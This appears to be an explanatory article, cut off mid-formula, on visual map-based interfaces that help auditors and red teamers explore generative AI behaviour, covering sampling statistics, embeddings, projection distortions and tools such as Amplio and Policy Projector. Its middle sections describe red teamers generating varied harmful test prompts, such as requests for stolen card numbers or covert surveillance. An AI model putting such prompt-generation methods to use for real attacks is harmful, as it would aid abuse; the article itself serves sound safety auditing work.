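# How Visual Interfaces Help Auditors Explore the Behaviour of Generative AI Models

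## How auditors explore a generative model

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images or other content in response to an instruction, called a prompt. Chatbots generate text, and Stable Diffusion, an openly available system, generates pictures from written descriptions. Auditors repeatedly test such a model with varied inputs and examine the outputs to learn how it behaves and what harm it may do. Visual interfaces for auditing arrange those outputs on a screen and help auditors decide what to try next. These interfaces often contain their own models, which write test prompts or sort results, so the model being audited is called the target model.

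Sometimes a single output reveals a fault. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) mentions invented content, leaks of sensitive data and evasion of safety filters. Other faults appear only across many outputs. If an image generator draws a man for nearly every prompt about a chief executive, no single picture is wrong, and an auditor who looks at three of them will probably see nothing odd.

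### Who audits

Developers test their own models before release, and the large AI companies employ red teams, specialists who act as attackers. Academic researchers audit models from outside the companies. Companies have also invited the public to take part. In 2021, Twitter ran a contest to find bias in its image-cropping algorithm, and at the DEF CON hacking conference, more than 2,000 hackers, students and researchers attacked chatbots from Meta, Google, OpenAI and other firms.

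Ordinary users notice things that specialists miss. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a project in which people with disabilities reviewed images from text-to-image systems and saw that the pictures kept showing disabled people as wheelchair users who were sad, lonely and inactive. However, when Deng and colleagues watched eleven members of the public test Stable Diffusion, most did not draw on their own experiences until the researchers told them to.

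A company can also have other models write attacks and score the replies with little supervision. Park and colleagues object that automated testers overlook harms specific to one domain and may share the blind spots of the models they test. But there are too few human auditors, and inventing harmful scenarios can distress them. Most of the auditing interfaces that researchers have built combine the two approaches, using software to widen the search and a person to judge the results.

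### Prompts, outputs and criteria

An auditor must choose which prompts to send, how many outputs to collect for each, and which criteria to apply. A criterion is a property used to judge or sort outputs, such as the gender of the person in a picture. The number of outputs matters because generators normally use random numbers, so the same prompt gives a different picture each time. Researchers call all the inputs an auditor could try the prompt space and all the outputs the target model could give in response the output space, and both are practically infinite.

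Even one question about one criterion takes a lot of work to answer. Suppose an auditor wants to know how an image generator depicts men and women at work, and picks 10 occupations, 5 settings (such as an office, a street and a kitchen) and 4 styles, from photograph to cartoon. That makes 10 × 5 × 4 = 200 prompts, and generating 30 outputs for each gives 6,000 images. At five seconds an image, looking at them all takes eight hours and twenty minutes. Writing the prompts in three languages would triple that time.

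Real audits are usually far smaller than the grid above. For *Vipera*, Huang, Eslami and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people with auditing experience, who most commonly reviewed around ten images at once. One, a developer, had generated about 30 images for each of 10 occupations, or about a twentieth of the number in the grid.

Auditors can also end up with many criteria for judging a single output. If a picture contains several people, the auditor can judge each person's clothing by its cultural character or by how well it suits the person's job. It is also not always clear how to apply a criterion. In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), industry practitioners audited a program that labels sentences as positive, negative or neutral. The program gave the label "positive" to a sentence about a single mother working to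 support her children, and the practitioners could not settle whether that was a mistake.

### The chance of seeing a behaviour

How many outputs are enough? Let p be the share of outputs to a given prompt that show some behaviour. One output fails to show it with probability 1 − p. If the outputs are independent of one another, all n of them fail to show it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is therefore

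1 − (1 − p)^n.

To reach a chance c, the auditor needs n to be at least ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p).

| Rate of the behaviour (p) | Chance of seeing it in 10 outputs | Chance in 30 outputs | Outputs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 99.9% | 14 |
| 2% | 18% | 45% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 2,995 |

An auditor who looks at ten images will thus miss a 2% behaviour more than four times in five. By the same formula, if a fault does not appear in thirty outputs, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that its rate is below about 10%. For n outputs without the fault, this upper limit is roughly 3/n.

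This assumes that the auditor notices the behaviour whenever it appears. If a tired reader catches only half the cases, a 2% behaviour is effectively a 1% behaviour, and the number of outputs needed rises from 149 to 299. The formula also applies to only one prompt, and p varies between prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that an output sampled from it shows a specific behaviour. The paper reports that many prompts had a small but non-zero elicitation probability, below 1%.

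This variation affects how an auditor should divide a fixed number of images among prompts. Suppose the auditor can generate 200 images and the grid has 200 prompts. If the behaviour appears in 2% of the outputs for every prompt, the auditor has a 98% chance of seeing it however the images are divided. But if it appears in half the outputs for one prompt and never for the other 199, generating one image per prompt gives a 50% chance of seeing it. Generating ten images for each of 20 randomly chosen prompts gives a chance of about 10%, because the auditor will most likely miss the one prompt that produces the behaviour.

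Researchers describe this as a trade-off between breadth, how many different things an auditor examines, and depth, how thoroughly the auditor examines each. Breadth does better in the comparison above, but an auditor can't estimate a proportion from a single image. Even 8 men in 10 pictures of a doctor is weak evidence that a generator favours men, because one that draws men and women equally often would produce a result at least that lopsided towards men about one time in 18. If 24 of 30 pictures show a man, the proportion is the same, but the chance of such a result falls to about one in 1,400.

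Some behaviours are too rare for auditors to find just by reading outputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with harmful outputs whose probability lies between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Even at one in 100,000, an auditor would need about 300,000 outputs according to the formula. Such events still matter. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that models now serve so many people that behaviour almost impossible to observe in testing will occur in public use. To observe it in testing, an auditor has to search for prompts that make it more likely.

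### Known and unknown failures

The calculations so far depend on the auditor knowing what to look for. A fixed test can count known failures. The tester writes a list of prompts and a scoring rule, runs both on each new version of the model, and compares the totals. No such list exists for failures that nobody has thought of yet. Huang and colleagues use "unknown unknowns" to mean criteria that nobody has explored yet. An auditor could count the men and women in all 6,000 pictures, get an excellent estimate, and never notice that the cleaners are always alone in dark rooms.

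*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* makes a similar distinction between estimating the statistics of rare events and exploring their structure and properties. In ordinary data analysis, the distinction goes back to the statistician John Tukey. Berret and Munzner (2022), in *Iceberg Sensemaking*, summarise a later version, in which exploratory analysis starts with the data and looks for a scheme that explains them, while confirmatory analysis starts with the scheme and looks for data to confirm it. Exploration supplies future fixed tests, because once somebody has noticed a pattern such as the wheelchairs, anybody can count how often it appears.

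Coverage is the share of a stated set of behaviours, topics or categories that an audit has examined, so a tool can measure it only if somebody has written the set down. Examining all 13 topics on a list does not show whether the list was a good one.

### How people make sense of what they find

Research on this kind of open-ended search is older than generative models. Much of it comes from the study of intelligence analysts, and Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card published an influential model of their work in 2005. *Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence* (Pirolli, 2006) describes the model as two loops. In the foraging loop, the analyst seeks information, filters it, and reads and extracts what looks useful. In the sensemaking loop, the analyst builds an explanation and revises it until it fits the evidence as well as possible. Analysts may work from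 data to theory or from theory to data, and in practice they mix the two as opportunities arise.

In this model, the analyst collects raw material in a "shoebox", puts the relevant pieces into an evidence file, organises them into a schema, forms a hypothesis and finally presents it. In an audit, the shoebox might hold 300 generated pictures, and the evidence file might hold the 40 that looked strange. The schema might group the pictures by occupation and clothing, and the hypothesis might be that the target model puts low-paid workers in dirty clothes regardless of the prompt.

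Berret and Munzner object that this account introduces schemas too late. People already hold unstated schemas before they see any data, and these influence what they collect. This seems true of audits, where an auditor who thinks of bias as a matter of gender and race will fill the shoebox with pictures chosen to show gender and race.

In *What Did My AI Learn?*, Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues applied the theory to model behaviour. They derived a framework of how data scientists come to understand a model, built an analysis tool on it, and watched ten data scientists use the tool to choose an image-captioning model. They found that the workflow matched how participants thought. This is encouraging, but the tool was designed around the framework, so the ten participants had little chance to contradict it.

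The framework has four stages: surprise, schemas, hypotheses and assessment. Rastogi and colleagues used it to analyse half-hour audits with AdaTest++, a tool that proposes new tests. One participant's audit of a question-answering bot illustrates the stages.

- **Surprise.** The participant noticed that the bot had repeated a question back instead of answering it.
- **Schemas.** The participant made a folder for such cases, and others for different failures, among them one for questions on which the bot could not do mathematics.
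- **Hypotheses.** To check the suspicion about mathematics, the participant took a sum and kept adding terms such as "+ 5" until the bot got it wrong.
- **Assessment.** Here the auditor would judge what the failures mean for the model's use. The study did not ask participants to go so far.

The participants who audited the sentence-labelling program did hardly any open exploration and did not begin with a surprise. They received 13 ready-made topics, and each picked one and started writing tests based on what they already knew about bias in algorithms.

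Making a sum larger until the bot gets it wrong can also mislead an auditor, because it shows that the bot can fail but not how often it does. Two participants did not save the sums that the bot got right. Another participant asked the tool for sentences showing bias against Mormons but never for unbiased sentences about them, so it is hard to tell whether merely mentioning the group changed the label. Rastogi and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the habit of collecting evidence for what one already suspects.

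Auditors usually check a suspicion by comparing outputs. Deng and colleagues observed a user who wondered whether an image generator gave people different possessions depending on who they were. The user started with a prompt about an African man and his car, then tried the same prompt set first in the United States and then in Africa. Intelligence analysts have a stricter procedure, in which they set several hypotheses against all the evidence in a table and try to disprove each one. Pirolli reports an experiment in which everyone showed some confirmation bias, but people who used this procedure distorted the evidence less. Novices benefited more than experts.

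### Measuring similarity

Both loops go faster when similar items sit side by side, and for that a computer needs a measure of similarity. The usual method starts from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or image, so that similar items get similar lists. A model trained for the purpose computes it, and real embeddings run to hundreds or thousands of numbers. Three are enough to show the principle. Suppose that three prompts have these embeddings:

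- "a doctor at work": (4, 3, 0)
- "a nurse at work": (3, 4, 0)
- "a beach at sunset": (0, 3, 4)

Cosine similarity compares the directions in which two lists point. To calculate it, we multiply the lists number by number, add up the products, and divide by the length of each list, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. All three lists here have length 5. For the doctor and the nurse, the products add up to 12 + 12 + 0 = 24, and 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. For the doctor and the beach, they add up to 0 + 9 + 0 = 9, which gives 0.36. A value of 1 means that the lists point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. Length has no effect, so (8, 6, 0) has a similarity of exactly 1 with the doctor's list.

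The similarity score between two embeddings reflects what the embedding model learned to treat as alike, which may not be what the auditor cares about. Two pictures of a doctor in the same corridor may have nearly identical embeddings even though one shows a man and the other a woman.

Auditing interfaces combine up to four parts. Maps use embeddings to place similar prompts or outputs near each other. Trees organise the things to check, from broad topics or objects to particular details. Labels, assigned by a model inside the tool, give each output a value for a criterion, and charts show how often each value occurs. Suggestions propose a prompt or criterion the auditor has not yet tried.

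## Maps that place similar prompts and outputs together

A map lets an auditor see hundreds or even millions of prompts or outputs at once. Each one is a dot, and dots lie close together when the items they represent have similar embeddings. The auditor can see which kinds of item are common, read a few from each area, and look for areas that no test has covered. To draw the map, the software embeds the items, reduces the embeddings to two dimensions, sorts the items into clusters and names the clusters. The tool designer's choices at each step change the map.

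### Choosing what to embed

Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot 400 questions about medicine, law and cooking, and the chatbot refuses to answer 60 of them. If the software embeds the prompts, the map will show three groups of questions with refusals scattered among them. If it embeds the outputs, the refusals will probably gather in one place, because they read much the same whatever the question was. A map of prompts is therefore useful for seeing what the auditor has asked so far, and a map of outputs for seeing what the target model does. If the software embeds each prompt together with its output, the map reflects both, but a long email in the prompt can outweigh the one-line summary in the output.

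Policy Projector, a tool for people who write rules about a model's behaviour, builds its map by embedding only the model's outputs. In *Policy Maps*, Lam, Bigham and colleagues (2025) found that this usually separated kinds of behaviour better than embedding the prompts, or the prompts and outputs together. For example, refusals gathered in one area and texts about vaccines in another. They acknowledge that the "best" map is a subjective judgement that depends on what the viewer wants to find.

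Designers of image maps must also decide what to embed. *PromptMap* (Adamkiewicz, Romanowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface for browsing example prompts together with the pictures they produce. A vision-language model, which can describe images in words, wrote down the main subject of each picture, and the software embedded that phrase rather than the picture itself. Two pictures of a lighthouse therefore appear close together even if one is a night photograph and the other a cartoon. An auditor could use such a map to find all the pictures of nurses, but if the phrase is just "a nurse", the map can't show that every nurse pictured is a woman.

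### From hundreds of numbers to two

Projection reduces embeddings to two dimensions, and it always loses some information. Even four items can be too many for a flat drawing to show accurately. If four texts are all equally unlike one another, three of them fit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, but no position for the fourth is the same distance from all three as they are from each other. Arranging the four in a square puts the diagonal pairs 41% farther apart than the others. Amplio, a tool built at Apple for extending sets of test prompts (Yeh, Ren and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring Empty Spaces*), uses embeddings of 768 numbers, and in 768 dimensions up to 769 items can all be the same distance from one another.

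The oldest common method is principal component analysis, or PCA. It finds the two directions at right angles along which the embeddings vary most, and plots each item's position along them. The map is like a shadow of the items, cast from the angle that spreads them out most. Items that differ only in directions the map leaves out land on top of each other.

Most auditing maps use t-SNE or UMAP, which give up accurate distances to keep neighbours together. For each item, t-SNE converts the distances to all other items into similarity scores that fall off along a bell curve. It adjusts the width of each item's curve so that every item has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, which the user sets and which is called the perplexity. It then scatters the items as dots on the screen, scores their similarity with a different curve, 1 / (1 + d²) for two dots at distance d, and gradually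 moves the dots until the two sets of scores match as closely as possible.

The second curve has a much longer tail than the first, which pushes groups apart. Suppose an item has a neighbour at distance 1 and a more distant item at distance 3, and its bell curve has width 1. The scores are e^(−0.5) = 0.61 for the neighbour and e^(−4.5) = 0.011 for the distant item, a ratio of about 55 to 1. If the neighbour ends up 1 unit away on the screen, its score there is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. To keep the ratio, the distant item needs a score of 0.5 / 55 = 0.009, which puts it 10.4 units away. It was three times as far away as the neighbour and is now about ten times as far. *Quantifying local and global fidelity of nonlinear embeddings* (Han, 2026) reports stretching of the same order of magnitude when t-SNE and UMAP are applied to real data.

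UMAP links each item to its nearest neighbours, with stronger links for closer ones. It then places the items as dots on a map, pulling linked dots together and pushing apart randomly chosen pairs that have no link. The user sets the number of neighbours and the minimum distance between dots, and these settings vary widely. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) used 5 neighbours and a minimum distance of 0.01 to map language-model outputs. *LangLasso* (Buchmüller, Collaris and colleagues, 2026) used 50 neighbours and 0.6 in a tool that describes clusters in words. A low number of neighbours tends to split the data into many small clusters and a high number gives fewer, broader ones, so the same outputs could appear to cover many topics or only a few.

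### Clusters, names and controls

Viewers can easily see islands of points on a map, but the software needs explicit groups to colour or count them. If a dataset has no categories, Amplio groups the items with k-means. This method picks k starting centres, assigns each item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. It always returns k clusters, even when the data form one even cloud. Two-dimensional maps attract more criticism than clustering, but clustering can arguably distort data more because it replaces each item's position with a single group label, according to *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025).

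Software can colour the map by clustering either the embeddings or the dots. If it clusters the dots, the colours will closely match the visible groups of dots, but they will also reproduce any mistakes in the projection. If it clusters the embeddings, one colour may appear in several parts of the screen, which is a sign to the auditor that the projection may have split a group.

The next step is to name the clusters, which Amplio does with GPT-4. For PromptMap, a person familiar with UMAP chose the label positions by hand, and a language model wrote each label from the 20 items nearest its position. Policy Projector uses a language model to condense the outputs into short phrases, groups similar phrases, and has a model write a name and a one-sentence test for each group. It draws each name at the median position of the matching outputs, so if they lie in two separate islands, the name can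 end up in the empty space between them.

The auditor then has to get from the overview to single items. PromptMap uses semantic zoom, which changes what the map shows as the user zooms in. From far away, the map shows only shading and a few labels. More labels appear closer in, and at the closest levels separate dots, some with small pictures, replace the shading. Pointing at a dot shows its prompt and image, and a search marks the 200 closest matches in red. Amplio adds filters for category and sentence length and a searchable table of all the prompts.

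### Looking for behaviour that no rule covers

Policy Projector shows how such a map can direct an audit. Its map can show cases, concepts and policies as separate layers. A case is one prompt with the target model's output. A concept is a named kind of content, such as "medical advice", with a definition that a language model applies to every case. A policy is an if-then rule, for example that if a text contains medical advice and an endorsement, the target model should suppress the endorsement. With these layers, a user can look for groups of cases that have no concept or policy nearby.

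When Lam and colleagues embedded only the outputs, UMAP tended to pile cases and concepts on top of each other in the middle of the screen. To separate them, the tool also embeds the names of the concepts and the conditions of the policies that apply to a case, and adds these embeddings to the case's own. For example, two outputs with the embeddings (4, 3, 0) and (0, 3, 4) have a cosine similarity of 0.36. If both match a concept whose name has the embedding (0, 5, 0), they become (4, 8, 0) and (0, 8, 4), and their similarity rises to 64 / 80 = 0.80.

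The new map is tidier, but it partly shows the tool's own labels. Two outputs may sit together because a classifier gave them the same concept, sometimes wrongly. Lam and colleagues compared the classifier's decisions with a human annotator's for ten concepts that users had written. The classifier found 99% of the cases that belonged to a concept, but only 67% of the cases it assigned to a concept belonged there. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that the added embeddings can hide patterns in the outputs themselves, and they encourage users to switch the additions off and redraw the map.

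Twelve Apple employees who worked on the safety of generative AI tested the tool. The target model, Meta's openly available Llama 3 8B, summarised emails and text messages. The map held 400 messages from human red teamers, each with its summary. Participants spent five minutes looking for gaps in an existing list of harm categories and five more looking for gaps with the tool. They then wrote policies. The session lasted an hour.

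Some participants worked mainly from the map. One looked for islands far from any concept and checked whether the cases under each concept lay close together. Those for "illegal activity" were close together, while those for "controversial topics" were widely spread, which fitted the participant's earlier complaint that the category was vague. Another noticed that the concept for conspiracy theories lay near controversial topics but far from disinformation, and took this as a sign that the definitions were inconsistent. Others preferred the table. One read through concepts in which the target model refused some requests and answered others, looking for a pattern in the messages.

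Four of the 12 participants had found no gaps in the list of categories without the tool, but all 12 found some with it. Together they wrote 24 policies, using 12 concepts from the list and 31 of their own, 28 of which were distinct. One participant saw that blocking summaries of violent messages could hide a threat from the person it was aimed at, and wrote a rule to show such summaries with a warning.

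This is good evidence that experts can find gaps with the tool, but weak evidence that the map helps them find more. Everyone used the list first and the tool second, so some of the additional gaps may have come from having five more minutes to think. The tool also suggested concepts and offered a table, and the study did not test the map separately. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not support reliable numerical conclusions about outcomes, and that participants from one company may have been inclined to like a new tool.

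Lam and colleagues tested the concept suggestions separately, using 338 conversations that people had labelled with 18 concepts. They hid eight of the concepts and checked whether the software suggested them. One run recovered 40% of the hidden concepts on average, and three runs together recovered 72.5%. If each run had an independent 40% chance of finding each concept, three runs would recover about 78% (1 − 0.6³), so the runs seem to miss some of the same concepts. The concepts that the software repeatedly missed included "adult content" and "conspiracy theories". The instructions had asked for harms, and the researchers suspect that these concepts seemed less harmful than violence or threats.

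### Filling the empty regions

While Policy Projector's users looked for outputs that no rule covered, Amplio's users look for parts of the map with few or no prompts and write new prompts to fill them. Yeh and colleagues had interviewed 12 practitioners at Apple, one of whom asked, "How do you know what's missing?" To help answer this, Amplio shows the existing prompts on a UMAP map. The user starts from one prompt, generates variations by one of three methods, and sees where they land on the map. Yeh and colleagues chose UMAP partly because it can add new dots to an existing map without redrawing it.

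One method adds or removes concepts. The concepts come from a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to express each embedding as a combination of a few recurring patterns. Yeh and colleagues trained one on 2.8 million prompts and conversation snippets, and it learned 10,000 patterns, to which a language model gave names. The user chooses concepts and a weight between −1 and 1 for each. If s is the embedding of the starting prompt, c₁, c₂ and so on are the concepts and w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights, the new embedding is

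s + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …

Another program, Vec2Text, converts the result back into words, and a language model repairs the grammar.

Interpolation moves in a straight line from one prompt towards another. The user draws an arrow on the map from a prompt with embedding s to one with embedding e, and the software calculates

s + α(e − s)

for evenly spaced values of α between 0 and 1. For three new prompts, these are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Vec2Text again produces the words. The last method does not use embeddings at all. The user gives a language model the starting prompt and an instruction, such as rewriting it in teenage slang, and can pick from instructions that the tool suggests.

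Yeh and colleagues tested the tool with 18 professional red teamers at Apple. They gave each participant the same random sample of 1,000 prompts from a dataset published by the AI company Anthropic, and asked them to make the set more diverse so that it would expose more harmful behaviour. Participants explored for about five minutes, then used each of the three methods for about eight minutes, in an order that varied between participants. Afterwards they rated the relevance, diversity and quality of the new prompts and ranked the methods. The table gives the averages per person.

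| Method | New prompts | Rounds of generation | Different starting prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 21.9 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| Interpolation | 19.1 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Language model | 26.6 | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| All methods | 67.7 | 12.2 | 7.0 |

The 18 participants produced 1,218 prompts in total. The differences between the methods were not statistically significant, and the counts mean little anyway because participants used a slider to choose how many prompts to generate per round. Participants rated the tool 4.67 out of 5 for ease of use and 4.78 for willingness to use it again. Fourteen ranked the language model as the most useful method, 14 ranked interpolation second, and ten ranked concepts last.

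One participant started from a question about spying on a girlfriend and added concepts for fraud, surveillance and manipulation. The new prompt asked about a service for watching people's "phones and knees". Interpolating between a request for stolen credit card numbers and a question about Donald Trump produced two questions side by side. The language model was easier to steer, but it kept sentence structures much the same, and six participants found that it refused to write what they wanted. Four people acknowledged that familiarity with language models might have influenced their ranking.

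Participants used the map to decide where to work. Seven started with clusters that had few dots, and four with outlying dots. The finished maps show new dots in formerly empty regions, and different participants tended to fill different regions. However, no group worked without the map, so the study can't show how much it helped. The participants' favourite method depended on the map's geometry only for the choice of a starting prompt. Participants did not send the new prompts to a target model, although one asked for this feature. The study therefore measured how easily experts produce varied prompts, not whether prompts from empty regions expose more failures.

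### Browsing a map compared with searching

PromptMap's studies included comparison groups. The participants were making images for themselves rather than auditing a generator, but they too had trouble knowing what to type. Adamkiewicz and colleagues had a language model expand 160 general categories, step by step, into 12.3 million prompts, which they arranged on the map by subject.

The larger study had 60 participants, recruited online, in three groups of 20. One group had only a box for typing prompts. Another could search DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts that people had written for Stable Diffusion, and saw the results as a grid of pictures. The third had PromptMap. Everyone made a desktop wallpaper and an image for a birthday card, then filled in standard questionnaires about workload, support for creativity and ease of use, and rated their own results.

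None of the questionnaires showed a significant difference between the groups. People without examples took 408 seconds per task on average, those with the search 549, and those with the map 623, but the paper reports no significant difference in time either. The study could easily have missed a real one, because comparing two groups of 20 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, and the gap between 408 and 623 seconds is about 0.7. PromptMap may well have slowed people down, which would matter to an auditor with a fixed amount of time.

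In the smaller study, 12 people used each of the three interfaces for up to ten minutes and then gave interviews. Without examples, they worked by trial and error, changing a word and looking at the result. With examples from either the map or the search, they browsed first and adapted a prompt they liked. They found the map's examples more varied, and said that seeing related themes together gave them ideas outside their original plan. They also found the map's dots hard to select and disliked having to click them to see the pictures. Some wanted a grid like the search interface's, but sorted by theme.

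The map and search drew on different collections of prompts, so the greater variety may come from the 12.3 million synthetic prompts rather than from the map. Still, the interviews suggest that examples change how people explore, and that grouping them by theme helps people move beyond their first idea. Auditors also need to do this, but neither study measured it by counting topics or ideas.

### Distances and sizes

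Critics have compared two-dimensional maps to art and to reading tea leaves. De Bodt and colleagues, 21 researchers who work on mapping methods, defend the maps as a way to generate hypotheses, which the researcher should then test by other means. Their examples include maps that revealed clusters of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts, and maps that helped expose duplicates and wrong labels. They also warn that visual impressions can be misleading and hard to overcome.

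Han measured how misleading these maps are by counting how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours in the original embeddings were still among its ten nearest on the map. The share was corrected for chance, so that a random map scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. For one million text passages, the best of seven maps, a variant of t-SNE, scored 0.309. On average, about seven of the ten dots closest to a passage on the map were not among its ten true nearest neighbours. The map can still group passages by subject, because in a collection of a million even the fiftieth-nearest passage is probably on the same subject. A cluster can be mostly about vaccines, for example, even if the order inside it is wrong.

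Han scored the overall layout in a similar way, by checking whether the map and the embeddings agree on which 30% to 50% of items lie closest to each item. On the same passages, PCA did best, with 0.283, and t-SNE scored about 0.06 lower. The t-SNE map was more faithful for groups of up to about 150,000 passages (15% of the collection), and the PCA map for larger groups. The 95% interval for this crossover ran from 79,100 to 221,700 passages. Han suggests using t-SNE to inspect the passages around a query and PCA to see which topics lie far apart. Across twelve large datasets, t-SNE was better for nearby items and PCA for overall layout clearly on six and narrowly on three. On two others, the difference in overall layout could have been due to chance, and on one t-SNE was better at both scales.

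A projection can stretch or compress parts of the data, glue different groups together, or tear one group apart, as *How Scale Breaks "Normalized Stress" and KL Divergence* (2025) explains. Tearing is a particular danger for auditors, who may mistake the pieces of one group for different kinds of behaviour. *EmbedOR* (2025) tested UMAP on images of handwritten digits and clothing and found that it drastically separated some items that were close neighbours in the original data. *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (2024) traces severe distortions to discontinuities in t-SNE and UMAP, where a tiny change in an item's embedding can make its dot jump elsewhere on the map. Such distortions can also create clusters that do not exist in the data.

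The size of an island is also unreliable, because t-SNE gives every item roughly the same effective number of neighbours, which spreads out tight groups and shrinks loose ones. Sixty nearly identical refusals can cover as much of the screen as sixty varied stories. One participant in the Policy Projector study hoped to use the map to check that each policy had enough training examples around it. Counting the matching cases would be safer than judging how crowded the region looks.

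To check a map for distortion, an Amplio user can select a prompt and highlight its ten nearest neighbours by cosine similarity in the original embeddings. If they lie on three different islands, the gaps between those islands mean little, at least for that prompt. Software can also show distortion across the whole map. *FADEx* (2026) proposes a score that is below 1 where the projection has shrunk a neighbourhood and above 1 where it has expanded it. On UMAP maps, the score's correlation with a standard ratio of distances before and after projection was between 0.7 and 1.0 on five datasets and moderate on two others. Colouring a map by such a score would show an auditor which islands to distrust.

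### Layouts that change

UMAP and t-SNE normally involve random choices, so the same data can produce a different map on each run. A cluster may move to the other side of the screen or split in two. LangLasso fixes these choices in advance, which makes the map repeatable but no more accurate. Policy Projector instead has a button for redrawing the map, so that users can look for patterns that persist across several versions.

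The choice of method also changes the map. *When Dimensionality Reduction Meets Graph (Drawing) Theory* (2024) reports that t-SNE and UMAP layouts of the same data agreed on only about half of the neighbourhoods. PCA has no random element, but its layout depends on which items are in the sample. On pictures of handwritten digits, Han found that PCA's score for overall layout was stable at about 0.30 in samples of 10,000 or more, but fell below 0.20 in four of six samples of 2,500 or 5,000. The maps in the Policy Projector and Amplio studies were smaller still, with 400 and 1,000 items.

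An auditor can test for this by splitting the data. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* divided its prompts at random into two halves with the same mix of styles and repeated the analysis on each. The results did not vary substantially. This is stronger evidence than redrawing the map of one dataset, because it also shows that the pattern does not depend on a few particular prompts.

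### Names that mislead

People who see a name on a cluster may never open the items inside it, so a wrong name can hide a finding. LangLasso tests machine-written descriptions most directly. The user draws a loop around some dots, and GPT-5-mini explains how they differ from the rest. Buchmüller and colleagues compared giving the model summary statistics for the selected and unselected items, a random 20% of the raw data, or all of the raw data.

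The model's descriptions were most accurate when it was given the statistics. With the 20% sample, it used vague phrases such as "much more common" and sometimes left out important features. On a dataset of bank customers, it missed that people without a housing loan were much more likely to open a deposit account. The full data were too long for the model in two of the four datasets. On a map of 333 penguins, the loop enclosed a cluster with several species. None of the three approaches produced a description that mentioned this, although the one based on statistics mentioned "broad variability".

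These were tables of measurements, so the results may not carry over to prompts and images. But they are a reason for caution about naming clusters of text by showing a model some examples, which is the usual method. PromptMap bases each label on the 20 items nearest to it. Even 20 random items would include a behaviour found in 2% of the cluster only about a third of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%), and the nearest items are probably less varied than a random sample. Even if the sample includes an unusual item, the model has to describe the whole cluster in a few words and will probably leave the exception out. Auditors can guard against this by opening items at the edges of a cluster as well as near its label, and by asking for counts along with the name.

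### Gaps that are not gaps

An empty region may mean that nobody has written a prompt of that kind, which would give the auditor something new to test. It may also be a meaningless gap that UMAP created by pushing two groups apart. Yeh and colleagues warn that the empty spaces and distances on their map may not match the original embeddings. They saw this mismatch in their own study because Amplio interpolates between the 768-number embeddings and only then places the new prompts on the screen. These prompts often landed well away from the arrow the user had drawn, and one red teamer no longer knew what the line was supposed to represent.

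There may also be no sensible prompt that belongs in the gap. When a participant tried to find one halfway between income tax and getting a dog drunk, the result was a muddled question about responsible pet care. Sometimes a prompt makes sense but the target model cannot carry it out. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that some of their synthetic prompts combined such unusual topics that the image generator did not draw them correctly. A region on a map of outputs may then stay empty however many prompts the auditor writes.

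An auditor can easily tell some of these cases apart. If the items on either side of a gap are close neighbours in the original embeddings, the gap is probably an artefact. Otherwise, the auditor can write a prompt that should fall between them, see where it lands, and send it to the target model. The map also contains only collected data. UMAP reserves no space for a topic that is absent from the data and unrelated to anything in it, so the topic does not appear as a hole. To find such topics, an auditor needs a list or another source of ideas from outside the map.

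## Maps that show where two groups of outputs differ

A map of one target model's outputs shows which kinds of output are common, but an auditor with no particular suspicion has little reason to open one cluster rather than another. Adding a second model's outputs to the same map helps the auditor choose. Two chatbots given the same prompts will behave similarly most of the time, so the auditor can start with the few regions where one has many outputs and the other has hardly any. This lets the auditor find behaviours that only one model shows without having to name them in advance.

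Anthropic compares this with editing a new edition of an encyclopedia. An editor who trusts last year's edition can use a change tracker and read only the new entries, because any new errors must be there. This saves a lot of reading, but the editor will miss any errors already in the old edition.

Comparing outputs can reveal habits that few auditors would think to test for. The maps in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* show text that four families of models wrote without being given a subject. GPT-OSS's text clustered in science and technology, Llama's in the liberal arts and DeepSeek's in religion, while Qwen often wrote multiple-choice exam questions. The pattern was much the same when a different model computed the embeddings.

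### How Hodoscope compares groups

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) applied the idea to AI agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps by running commands, reading files and editing code. Few people could read many records of this work in full. *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) reports an average of more than 35,000 lines per record across 3,973 records.

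Hodoscope first splits each record into actions, such as running one command. A language model then summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for the likely reason. It is instructed to describe a failed action as a failure and to leave out the names of files and software libraries. Two agents that look up a function in different projects should therefore get nearly the same summary. Without this step, the dots could group by project instead of by behaviour.

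The software embeds the summaries and projects them with t-SNE. Zhong and colleagues also tried PCA, UMAP and two other methods and found t-SNE's clusters the easiest to interpret, though they are subject to the usual distortions. Before the projection, the software copies items from the smaller groups, with tiny random shifts, until every group is as large as the largest. This keeps the largest group from dominating the layout. The software discards the copies after the projection.

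Next, Hodoscope estimates how crowded each part of the map is with each group's dots. It places a small bell-shaped mound on every dot and adds up the heights. For a group of n dots at distances d₁, d₂, … dₙ from a point p, the density is

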